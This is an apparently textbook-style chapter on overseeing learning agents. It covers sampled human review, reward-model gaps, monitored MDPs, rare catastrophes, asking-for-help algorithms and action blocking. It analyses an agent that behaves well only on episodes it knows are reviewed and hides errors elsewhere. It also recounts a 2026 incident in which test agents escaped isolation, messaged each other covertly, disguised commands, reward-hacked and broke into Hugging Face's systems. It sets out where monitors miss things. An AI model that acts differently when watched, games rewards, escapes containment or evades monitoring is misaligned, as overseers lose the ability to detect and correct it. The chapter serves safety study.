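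Suppose the software agent's average predicted reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90 in a month. The expert scores a fresh random sample of 400 changes as 0 or 1, and the scores average 0.65. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 400) = 0.024

The true average is therefore probably between 0.60 and 0.70. The reward model scores the agent's work about 0.25 too high, a gap of more than ten standard errors, so sampling error can't explain it.

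The sample does not prove that the agent has become worse. If 400 labels averaged 0.70 a month ago, the fall of 0.05 is only 1.5 times its standard error of 0.033. The developer would need about 700 labels in each month for a fall of that size to reach two standard errors. But the current labels already show that the predicted improvement of 0.20 did not happen.

Splitting the sample shows where the reward model goes wrong:

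| Kind of change | Labels | Average prediction | Average score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides error messages | 100 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Everything else | 300 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| All changes | 400 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The developer would use the extra labels mainly on changes that hide errors, and would record each episode's chance of selection in order to correct for it in later averages.

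If the developer acts on any gap of more than two standard errors, even a perfectly accurate reward model will cause a false alarm in about one check in 20. At three standard errors, this falls to about one in 370. Each check also takes time, because at p = 1% the agent has to complete 40,000 episodes to provide a sample of 400, which the overseer then has to label. If training continues meanwhile, the sample mixes several versions of the policy. The developer can avoid this by pausing training and labelling a larger share of one batch.

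A small average gap is not enough. If the reward model gives all eight attempts at a request the same score, the average score may be exactly right, but under a method like GRPO the policy learns nothing from them. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore recommends testing whether rewards distinguish between responses the policy produces during training, especially responses to the same request.

The checks have to continue throughout training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that commercial developers keep updating the labels, the reward models and the test questions, and rarely train on human feedback in a single pass.

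### Choosing episodes after they end

The fresh sample is useful only if the agent behaves the same way whether or not the expert will review its work. Suppose the expert and the reward model both give careful code an average score of 0.80. Code that hides errors gets 0.50 from the expert but 0.90 from the reward model. The developer uses the corrected reward from the section on predicting the overseer's judgment, with p = 1%.

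If the agent can't tell which episodes the expert will label, hiding errors earns 0.50 on average and careful code earns 0.80, so training favours careful code. If it can tell, it faces two sets of incentives:

| Episode | Reward for careful code | Reward for hiding errors |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 0.80 | 0.90 − 0.40/0.01 = −39.1 |
| Unlabelled | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The highest-scoring policy writes careful code in the 1% of episodes that the expert will see and hides errors in the rest. Its true average score is about 0.50. But in the fresh sample, predictions and scores both average 0.80, so the check doesn't detect the errors.

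The developer can still detect the problem by comparing the reward model's average predictions on labelled and unlabelled episodes. With random selection, the two averages should be about the same, but here the average is 0.80 on labelled episodes and 0.90 on unlabelled ones. The comparison would miss the problem if the reward model rated both kinds of code equally, so the developer should also prevent the agent from telling which episodes are labelled.

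Christiano's counterfactual oversight waits until the agent has acted before choosing which episodes to label. If the developer chooses them beforehand, the choice can leak to the agent. Episodes marked for review might run on a different server, keep more detailed logs or arrive only during the expert's working hours. Labelling every hundredth episode is also predictable. It is safer to let the episode finish, lock its record, and then draw a random number on a computer that the agent can't reach.

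The agent must not be able to influence which episodes are sampled. Leaving out episodes that crash, or changes too long to read, would give it a way to avoid bad scores, as discarding invalid commands did for Composer. Every episode that starts should therefore keep its chance of selection, and the expert should score every one selected. Ordinary customer requests make better samples than artificial tests, because a model might recognise a test from its wording and behave differently.

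### When the agent's actions decide whether it sees a reward

Sometimes the developer can't make labelling independent of what the agent does. For example, the agent may choose which servers to use, while the expert has no access to some customers' servers. Researchers model such cases as monitored Markov decision processes. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the agent's action in each state determines how likely each next state is and brings a reward. The monitored version adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees that reward.

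Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, describe three signals at each step:

- The environment reward measures how well the agent did the task. It exists whether or not the agent sees it.
- The monitor reward is usually a cost, such as the price of a review. The agent always sees it.
- The observed reward is either the true environment reward or a symbol, ⊥, meaning that no reward was visible.

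The agent tries to maximise the total of the environment and monitor rewards, including the ones it never sees. Krueger and colleagues had studied the special case where the agent can see any reward for a fixed penalty. In the general version, an earlier action, such as pressing a button, can affect which rewards are visible later, and some rewards may never be visible.

A tempting shortcut is to count ⊥ as zero. The table shows what happens if monitoring costs 0.2.

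| True reward | Total if monitored | Total if the unseen reward counts as zero | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, for good work | 0.8 | 0 | To request monitoring |
| −1, for damage | −1.2 | 0 | To avoid monitoring |

The good or harm an agent does in an episode is the same whether or not the overseer labels it. Inverse-probability weighting can still count unlabelled rewards as zero because it divides the labelled ones by a known probability of selection, but here the agent can change that probability through its own actions.

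In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025) tested the shortcut on a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for overwatering and loses 0.2 for each step on which it requests to see its reward. The learner that counted unseen rewards as zero kept requesting its reward at every step. A second learner discarded the steps with unseen rewards and made a request whenever it watered. A third trained a reward model on the visible rewards and used the model's predictions everywhere. It soon stopped making requests and learned to water almost perfectly.

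A reward model can also help where monitoring is impossible. In another test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of a room but learned to water plants equally well on both sides. Then the researchers put cacti in the right half and deducted 1 point each time the robot watered one. The robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the other plants.

Training the policy more cautiously reduced such mistakes. The researchers trained 500 reward models, repeatedly drew ten at random and trained the policy on the average of the five least favourable, or on the least favourable alone. This cut watering by about four-fifths on the unfamiliar plant that the ordinary policy watered most, and slightly increased watering of familiar plants. Like active selection by disagreement, the method offers no protection if all the reward models make the same mistake.

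### Rewards that stay hidden

If an agent can never get evidence about a reward, learning can't settle what it should do. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice of three paths. One leads to gold, one to a snake, and the third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never find out which. Under the paper's rule, the agent assumes the worst and takes the gold.

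The agent considers every set of rewards that is consistent with what it could observe. It assigns each permanently hidden reward its lowest possible value and chooses the best policy for that case, called a minimax-optimal policy. This policy sometimes gives up a treasure, but no other policy has a better guaranteed result. The rule requires a known lower limit on the reward, and it applies only after the agent has tried to make the reward visible.

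Getting the agent to try is difficult because ordinary optimism fails here, as it did when labels had a price. Parisi and colleagues describe a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first accepts a penalty for pressing a button. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins are equally valuable and takes the nearer one. It sees no reward, so nothing corrects its assumption, and it takes the same coin every time.

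Their 2024 algorithm separates exploring from earning rewards. It finds the combination of state and action that the agent has tried least often and calculates:

log(total steps so far) / number of times the agent has tried that combination

If the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the agent goes there and tries the action, even if it looks unrewarding. Otherwise, it takes the action that currently looks best. After 10,000 steps, the ratio is 1.8 for a combination tried five times and 0.09 for one tried 100 times, so with a threshold of 1 the agent would explore only in the first case. Parisi and colleagues proved that the agent eventually learns the best policy, provided it can observe every reward under some circumstances. The algorithm also outperformed existing algorithms on a set of small simulated tasks.

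The 2025 algorithm drops that condition. Kazemipour and colleagues made the agent optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times and pessimistic about those it has never seen. Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from investigating rewards that are merely hard to observe, so a second part of the algorithm makes it look for them. Kazemipour and colleagues proved an upper bound on the number of steps the agent needs to get close to a minimax-optimal policy, which they describe as the first for this problem. Their algorithm learned faster than the 2024 one on about four dozen benchmarks, and faster still when it was given the monitor's workings in advance.

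Both algorithms keep a separate count for every combination of state and action. Even the plant-watering task has more than 10¹⁸ states, so neither algorithm could handle it in this form, let alone a software agent's work. Both also learn by trying each action many times, so a developer can use them only when every action is safe to try.

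## Why a sample misses rare catastrophic actions

Suppose that the software agent permanently deletes a customer's live database once in every 100,000 episodes, and that each deletion does $10 million of harm. In 1,000,000 episodes, we expect 10 deletions. If the expert labels a random 1% of episodes, the expected number of labelled deletions is 0.1. The chance that the expert labels none is:

(1 − 0.01 × 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 90%

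The table shows how slowly this chance falls as the developer buys more labels, using the earlier price of $150 each.

| Sampling rate (p) | Labels | Cost | Expected labelled deletions | Chance that the expert labels none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | $1.5 million | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10% | 100,000 | $15 million | 1 | 37% |
| 30% | 300,000 | $45 million | 3 | 5% |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | $150 million | 10 | below 0.01% |

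The expert has to review 30% of episodes to have a 95% chance of labelling at least one deletion. At an hour per episode, that would take one person about 150 years.

### What a clean sample rules out

A developer who finds no deletions in 10,000 random labels might conclude that the agent is safe. But many failure rates are consistent with that result. If a share q of episodes contains a deletion, the chance of finding none in n labels is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance drops to 5%:

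(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 10,000 clean labels, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 300 deletions per million episodes. That is 30 times the true rate in the example, and 300 deletions would cause $3 billion of harm. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean labels, and 1 in a million takes three million, three times as many episodes as the agent has run.

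A clean sample should hardly change the developer's opinion about a danger this rare. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent deletes databases at the rate in the example, and a 50% chance that it never does. A clean sample would occur with 90% probability in the first case and 100% in the second. After seeing one, the developer should still think there is about a 47% chance that the agent deletes databases.

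The bound also assumes that the expert recognises every deletion. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 600 per million. It also applies only to the policy that produced the sample. If the developer retrained the agent 100 times during the million episodes, each version has only about 100 labels. All the labels together limit the average failure rate across the versions, but the bound for the latest version is about 3%.

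A failure rate measured in one setting also may not hold in another. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that the company cannot put a model in every possible environment, so it relies on narrower tests. The company also found that models that reasoned a lot about how a test worked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, a difference that happened to be in the safe direction.

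### Why the penalty does not reach the policy

If the expert never labels a deletion, training never discourages it, and may encourage it if the reward model scores the episode highly.

If the expert does label a deletion, the label comes too late for that customer, because the expert reviews only finished episodes. This would be true even at p = 100%. Sampling adds to the delay, since at p = 1% an average of 99 deletions go unseen before the expert labels one.

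A developer might hope to make up for the rarity of the labels with a very large penalty. Suppose that a good software change scores 1 and is worth $10, so a $10 million deletion scores −1,000,000. Averaged over all episodes, deletions cost 10 points each time the agent runs, far more than its good work earns. Inverse-probability weighting divides the penalty by p, so a labelled deletion counts as −100 million. The estimate is then right on average, but almost never right in any actual set of a million episodes:

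| Labelled deletions | Chance | Estimated cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0 |
| One | 9.0% | 100 points |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 200 points or more |

The true value is 10 points, and none of these estimates is close to it. A larger penalty would not help, because it would increase the estimates in the last two rows and leave the first row at zero.

This can make the dangerous policy look better than the safe one. Suppose the deletions happen because the agent has stopped asking customers to confirm risky commands, and that this raises its average score on ordinary requests from 0.80 to 0.85. With 10,000 labels for each policy, the developer will almost certainly detect the gain of 0.05 but has a 90% chance of seeing no sign of the loss of 10.

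In the other 10% of cases, a score of −100 million would outweigh everything else in the training step. If the developer prevents this by clipping weighted scores at −100, the average penalty for deletions falls from 10 points per episode to 0.00001, which is less than the average reward gained by skipping the confirmation step.

### Why the chances multiply

The regret bounds in earlier sections add up losses, so a learner can make up for a bad decision with many good ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum with a product. It defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors as well as larger-scale disasters.

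In each round, their learner sees an input and chooses an action. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. Multiplying the payoffs gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

If the software agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deleting a database in each episode, its payoff per episode is 0.99999. Over a million episodes, the payoffs add up to 999,990 out of a possible 1,000,000, which looks excellent. But their product, which is the probability that the agent never deletes a database, is about 0.000045, or 1 in 22,000.

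An ordinary guarantee on a learner's total shortfall is far too weak to ensure that it avoids catastrophe. If the shortfall grows like √T, it could reach 1,000 over a million rounds, an average of 0.001 per round. The learner would be succeeding by the usual standard, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe would be practically zero. For a 99% chance over the same million rounds, the total shortfall must be about 0.01, an average of 1 in 100 million per round.

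When the learner asks for help, an overseer, whom Plaut and colleagues call a mentor, shows what they would do with the current input, and the learner does it. The learner never sees the payoffs, because in real life we can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The aim is for regret to approach zero over a long period while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds, so that the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinearly).

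### Too few questions

Plaut and colleagues first prove that a learner cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe with a sublinear number of queries. For any such learner, there are situations in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the learner will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

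The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. Each section has one safe action and one slightly dangerous action. The danger is greatest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges. Which action is safe varies independently from section to section, so the mentor's action in one section gives the learner no information about the others. The learner has to guess in any section where it has not asked the mentor, and it guesses wrong about half of the time.

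Suppose there are 1,000,000 rounds, 25,000 sections and 1,000 queries. The learner can learn the safe action in at most 4% of the sections, so it takes the dangerous action about 480,000 times. If the danger changes at the fastest rate the proof allows, each of these actions has, on average, a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then 4.8, and the learner's chance of avoiding all of them is less than 1%. To extend the argument to longer periods, the number of sections must grow faster than the number of queries but more slowly than the number of rounds.

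The theorem covers only learners whose query rate falls towards zero, so it does not formally apply to a developer who always labels 1% of episodes. But by a similar calculation, a learner that queries the overseer in 1% of rounds has at most about a 4% chance of avoiding catastrophe if there are twice as many sections as queries. The theorem does apply to a developer who keeps the number of labels fixed while running more and more episodes. That is a sensible way to save money when the aim is to control average regret, but it is dangerous when the aim is to avoid catastrophe.

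This is a worst case, and real situations usually have more structure than 25,000 independent coin flips. For example, the expert's reasons for refusing to delete a live database apply to many requests.

### When asking for help works

Plaut and colleagues then show what kind of structure is enough. Their positive result relies on two conditions.

The first is local generalisation: if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is nearly as safe for a similar input. Write x and x′ for two inputs, m(x′) for the mentor's action at x′, and μ(x, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action a at x. The condition is:

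| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L × distance between x and x′

L is a constant that limits how quickly the danger can grow as the inputs become less alike. The impossible example satisfies this condition, so the condition is not enough on its own.

The other condition is that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known class of policies that is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. Suppose the mentor approves a database command if its risk score is below some threshold and refuses it otherwise, but the agent does not know the threshold. The class of threshold policies has a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold approves the riskier of two commands and refuses the safer one. In the impossible example, the VC dimension equals the number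 of sections and grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are somewhat spread out, so that no small region receives a disproportionately large number of them. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

Under these conditions, the learner combines two kinds of query:

1. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently. This is a version of the textbook method described in the section on random labelling.
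2. In the other rounds, it draws a candidate policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action it proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor took that same action. If even that input is too different, it asks the mentor.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The random queries keep the number of mistakes small, and the queries about unfamiliar inputs limit the danger of each mistake. If the learner mistakenly proposes to run a command, it goes ahead only if the mentor ran that command in a very similar situation, so by local generalisation the command is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice. The total danger is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by this small difference in safety. Both the regret and the share of rounds with a query approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

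The speed of this improvement depends on n, the number of values needed to describe an input. The bound on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the bound on the share of rounds with a query shrinks like T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives these factors for a million rounds. They leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the guarantee scales but aren't predictions of actual regret or query rates.

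| Numbers describing each input (n) | Factor for regret | Factor for the share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

If each input is described by ten numbers, the last factor would take 10⁴² rounds to fall to 10%. Describing a coding request and all the code it refers to takes far more than ten. The learner does not have to know which description makes similar inputs similarly safe, since it only needs a score for how unfamiliar an input is. But the guarantee is useful only if some short description has that property.

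Local generalisation may also fail for software. The same command can clear a test database or destroy a live one, and the two situations may differ by a single word in a settings file. If the agent's measure of similarity puts them close together, L must be very large, and the regret bound grows in proportion to L. Some condition of this kind is still necessary, however. Plaut and colleagues prove that without one, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even when the mentor's policy is learnable.

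The mentor also has to be very safe, because the guarantee is only that the learner will do nearly as well as the mentor. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in each round would almost certainly cause one within a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe in some application, it may be better not to use AI there.

The most important difference from sampled review is that this learner asks before it acts, and the mentor's answer determines what it does. An expert who samples finished episodes could give just as many answers, but each would arrive after the action it concerned. Even the random queries in the first step, which resemble random labelling, protect the round in which the learner makes them. But the mentor must be available at once, or the agent has to wait for the answer.

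### Mistakes that change the future

The 2024 result covers only part of what the software agent does. The learner's sole aim is to avoid catastrophe, so it gets no credit for writing good code. The learner is also compared with a mentor who faces the same inputs, although the agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. Plaut and colleagues ended the paper by asking whether a learner with only one attempt could earn high rewards with few queries when some actions are irreversible.

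*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a learner can avoid irreversible mistakes by asking for help. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever (Heaven) and the other to low rewards forever (Hell). A learner with no help or prior knowledge cannot tell which is which, and after trying one it cannot go back.

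Many earlier results avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake or that someone regularly resets its environment. Others compare the learner only with the best result still possible after its mistakes. By that standard, a learner in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there leads to anything better. The 2025 paper instead starts the learner and the mentor in the same place, lets each take its own actions, and compares their total rewards.

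Under this comparison, a learner can have sublinear regret only if its chance of an early catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Suppose such a catastrophe makes the learner lose one point in every remaining round. A 1% chance of it at the start would lower the expected total by about 0.01 × T, which is linear in T.

Plaut and colleagues reach this result by building on ordinary learning algorithms in three steps:

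- They take an algorithm that receives feedback in every round and adapt it to receive feedback only when it asks.
- They make it ask for help in unfamiliar situations, which lets it avoid catastrophe.
- They prove that an algorithm that avoids catastrophe in this general sense also earns high rewards when its actions have lasting effects, without any further changes.

The last step is surprising because avoiding catastrophe in one environment does not normally guarantee good performance there. The step holds because the algorithm's guarantee covers every environment that meets the conditions. To meet this guarantee, the algorithm must follow the mentor closely, and the mentor's actions also earn the rewards.

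Both the regret and the number of queries are sublinear. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that a learner can become self-sufficient and earn high rewards in an unknown, unlimited environment where mistakes can be permanent. The proof still has the limits of needing local generalisation and a learnable mentor policy, and of bounds that worsen rapidly as the inputs gain dimensions. As in the earlier paper, the learner receives the mentor's answer before it acts.

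### When the test is itself dangerous

Both papers accept that a developer could train an agent entirely in a laboratory where every mistake is recoverable. The danger they discuss comes afterwards, when the agent meets new situations in the real world. An incident in July 2026 showed that the laboratory may not be safe either.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of several models' hacking abilities in an environment designed to isolate them from the internet. The agents got out and broke into parts of the research systems at OpenAI and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The agents were trying to pass the test, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.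 Many of them had tasks that may have been impossible.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out an investigation with the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack, apparently to learn how the test would be scored.

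These episodes were tests, but the behaviour had begun in training. In May and June, agents in training runs had already found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The automated graders had scored these episodes on whether the agents completed the task, not on how they did it.

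A small sample is likely to miss a rare failure, but the incident involved about 700 agents. If an expert had reviewed a random 1% of the finished runs, to take an illustrative rate, they would probably have seen around seven of those agents, and the chance of seeing none would have been less than one in a thousand. But the reviews would have come after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems.

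METR found that a single agent, out of tens of thousands, had earlier set up the main message board, and that more than 50 others were using it within a few hours. A 1% sample would have had a 99% chance of missing that agent. The calculations at the start of this section assume that episodes are independent, but here one unusual episode affected hundreds of others.

### What OpenAI reviewed before and after

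Before the incident, OpenAI used AI models to monitor its agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. In August, OpenAI said this monitoring had covered many of its most advanced training runs and a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. It had not covered the tests in which the incident happened. The company's technical report has a slightly different emphasis, saying the monitoring had historically focused on internal coding and not on research. Neither the August statement nor the report gives a sampling rate.

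More monitoring might not have been enough, because people at OpenAI had seen some of the signs. A team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, but those on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the technical report as showing that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The agents reached the internet again on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI stopped them after an alert on July 19.

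Reviewing the records afterwards was also difficult. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They estimate that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, though this includes their experiments. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised commands it was running, always on a small scale. However, OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had altered the records that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

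In August, OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol (one of the two models involved in the attack) use tools in training or testing. For models of the more advanced Astra class, it requires monitoring of all tool use. The company said its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave more details in October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). In a replay of the incident, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* points out that the company ran the replay itself and that nobody has published an independent check. In a real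 incident in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later.

In the October system, a first check that uses little compute looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes to a more careful AI reviewer. Anything harmful that the first check misses therefore has a 95% chance of never reaching the reviewer. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced training runs skip the first check and go straight to the AI reviewer. The reviewer examines the agent's work at the end of each turn, after the agent has already acted.

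## Adding checks for actions that cannot be undone

To prevent the software agent from deleting a database, someone has to judge the command before the agent runs it, as the mentor does in Plaut and colleagues' theorems. A developer can also look for dangerous behaviour in tests, ask the overseer about situations that have not happened yet, and estimate the chance of failures too rare to observe. These methods help the developer decide whether to deploy an agent and what to train it to avoid, but they don't stop an action already under way.

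### Approving actions before they happen

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested pre-action review on three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a researcher watched the game at reduced speed and checked every action the agent proposed. If an action would lead to a catastrophe, the researcher replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. A neural network called the blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and took over for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

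Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers picked one outcome in each game to forbid as a stand-in for a catastrophe. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these outcomes per game.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Catastrophes with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
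| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 1 in 10,000 frames, down from 1 in 200 |

Penalties without blocking worked less well, and agents trained this way never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game tried to enter the forbidden zone about once every 80 episodes. The attempts ended only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always take its preferred action. The agent apparently kept forgetting the danger as it learned other things, so the block had to stay in place.

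The Road Runner agent could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's training labels and retrained it. Deaths fell by a factor of 20, but some still occurred.

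Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time with a simple formula:

time = seconds per decision × decisions per dangerous action × dangerous examples needed

For Pong, this is 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The middle number was small because an untrained agent often tries dangerous actions, and it rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. Starting with such an agent would have required about 110 days of uninterrupted watching to teach one very simple rule. For Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent takes far longer to reach all the dangerous places, Saunders and colleagues estimated at least a year.

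A human overseer could save time by watching only when the agent is near danger or somewhere unfamiliar. But then the rule for calling the overseer must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. If the work can wait, the system can block any suspicious action and let the overseer judge it later.

Robotics researchers have since found ways to learn more from each intervention. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one method that stores a person's corrections as training data and another that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the correction itself doesn't have to be close to ideal. Most such systems still need an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second AI agent, which learns alongside the policy, and keeps human takeover as a backup. This requires less human attention, but a person who relies on the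 second agent for warnings may not notice the cases it misses.

Instead of a learned blocker, the developer of the software agent could start with a fixed rule that the database requires an expert's approval for permanent deletions. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains such a command and that each approval takes ten minutes. Over 1,000,000 episodes, the expert would spend about 167 hours, or $25,000 at $150 an hour. If ten of the commands would destroy live data and the expert wrongly approves one, the check prevents the other nine. Labelling a random 1% of finished episodes would cost $1.5 million and could prevent such deletions only by changing what the agent does later.

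The saving depends on keeping the list short. If 0.8% of actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's rough estimate, and each episode contained 100 actions, the expert would have to approve 800,000 actions, which would cost $2 million even at a minute each. But a short list misses some harmful actions. The agent could do the same damage by overwriting every record with blanks, or through several steps that each look harmless. Saunders and colleagues thought hand-written rules would not be enough in complex settings where accidents take many forms.

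### Searching for failures

A developer can look for missing rules by trying to make the agent fail in a test environment. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, did this for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. Random testing gave them too few failures to learn from, so they used failures from earlier in training, when the agents were less reliable. From these, a neural network learned to predict how likely the agent was to fail from a given starting condition, such as the shape of the track. The search then repeated two steps:

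1. Draw many starting conditions at random and score them with the predictor, which is cheap.
2. Run the agent from the condition with the highest predicted chance of failure.

The table gives the typical number of episodes before the first failure.

| Task | Failure | Random testing | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Hitting a wall | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing humanoid | Falling over | 110,000 | 33 |

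The simulators detected these failures automatically. If an expert had to spend an hour on each humanoid episode, guided search would take 33 hours and random testing about 55 years of full-time work.

The same predictor can help estimate the failure rate. The developer tests dangerous-looking conditions more often and gives each result from them proportionally less weight, as with actively selected labels. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, compared with 510,000 for random testing. The better estimates also helped the researchers choose between versions of the agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions, so it could not rank them.

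The approach assumes that the final agent's failures are related to those of earlier versions. If an early version of the software agent deleted databases because it misread a settings file, the predictor would rate similar files as dangerous. But it might give a very low score to a situation in which the latest version deletes data to free up disk space, because no earlier version did this. The search could then find the first problem within hours and, after the developer fixed it, find nothing more even though the second problem remained.

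A search that finds no failures is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. If 10,000 randomly chosen tests find no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. The same result from tests chosen by a predictor gives no such limit unless the developer also knows how well the predictor covers the remaining failures. If the predictor underrates some dangerous conditions, a limited number of tests will usually miss them, and even the weighted estimate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the amount of testing compared with random testing alone.

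Adversarial training goes further by using the failures as training examples. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, where a language model continued short stories and a separate classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. They counted any injury the classifier let through as a catastrophic failure.

Contractors wrote examples that fooled the classifier, a language model paraphrased some of them, and the researchers retrained the classifier on the results. The contractors then attacked it again with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. People labelled all 166,210 of the final classifier's training examples, about 18,900 of which came from the attacks.

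| Average time to fool the classifier | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The classifier became about twice as hard to fool, but contractors could still do it in less than an hour. Most of the remaining weaknesses seemed to have been there from the start, since examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often. The contractors' later examples tended to be mild or ambiguous, but the researchers produced more blatant ones when they attacked the classifier themselves using different tricks. The time it takes to find a failure therefore depends on the people searching as well as on the system.

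Random testing could hardly detect the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues had people label 100,033 ordinary continuations at least twice each, and 2,447 contained an injury. One of the four classifiers missed three of these, and the others missed two each. All four used very strict thresholds, which rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations. This did not noticeably reduce the quality of the stories, because the model could write another sentence. A software agent whose developer blocked a quarter of its harmless commands would probably be much less useful.

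### Asking about situations that have not happened

The overseer can also judge a catastrophe that exists only as a description. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the environment works, then uses that model to generate imaginary behaviour of four kinds:

- behaviour on which several reward models disagree;
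- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose undeserved high scores;
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
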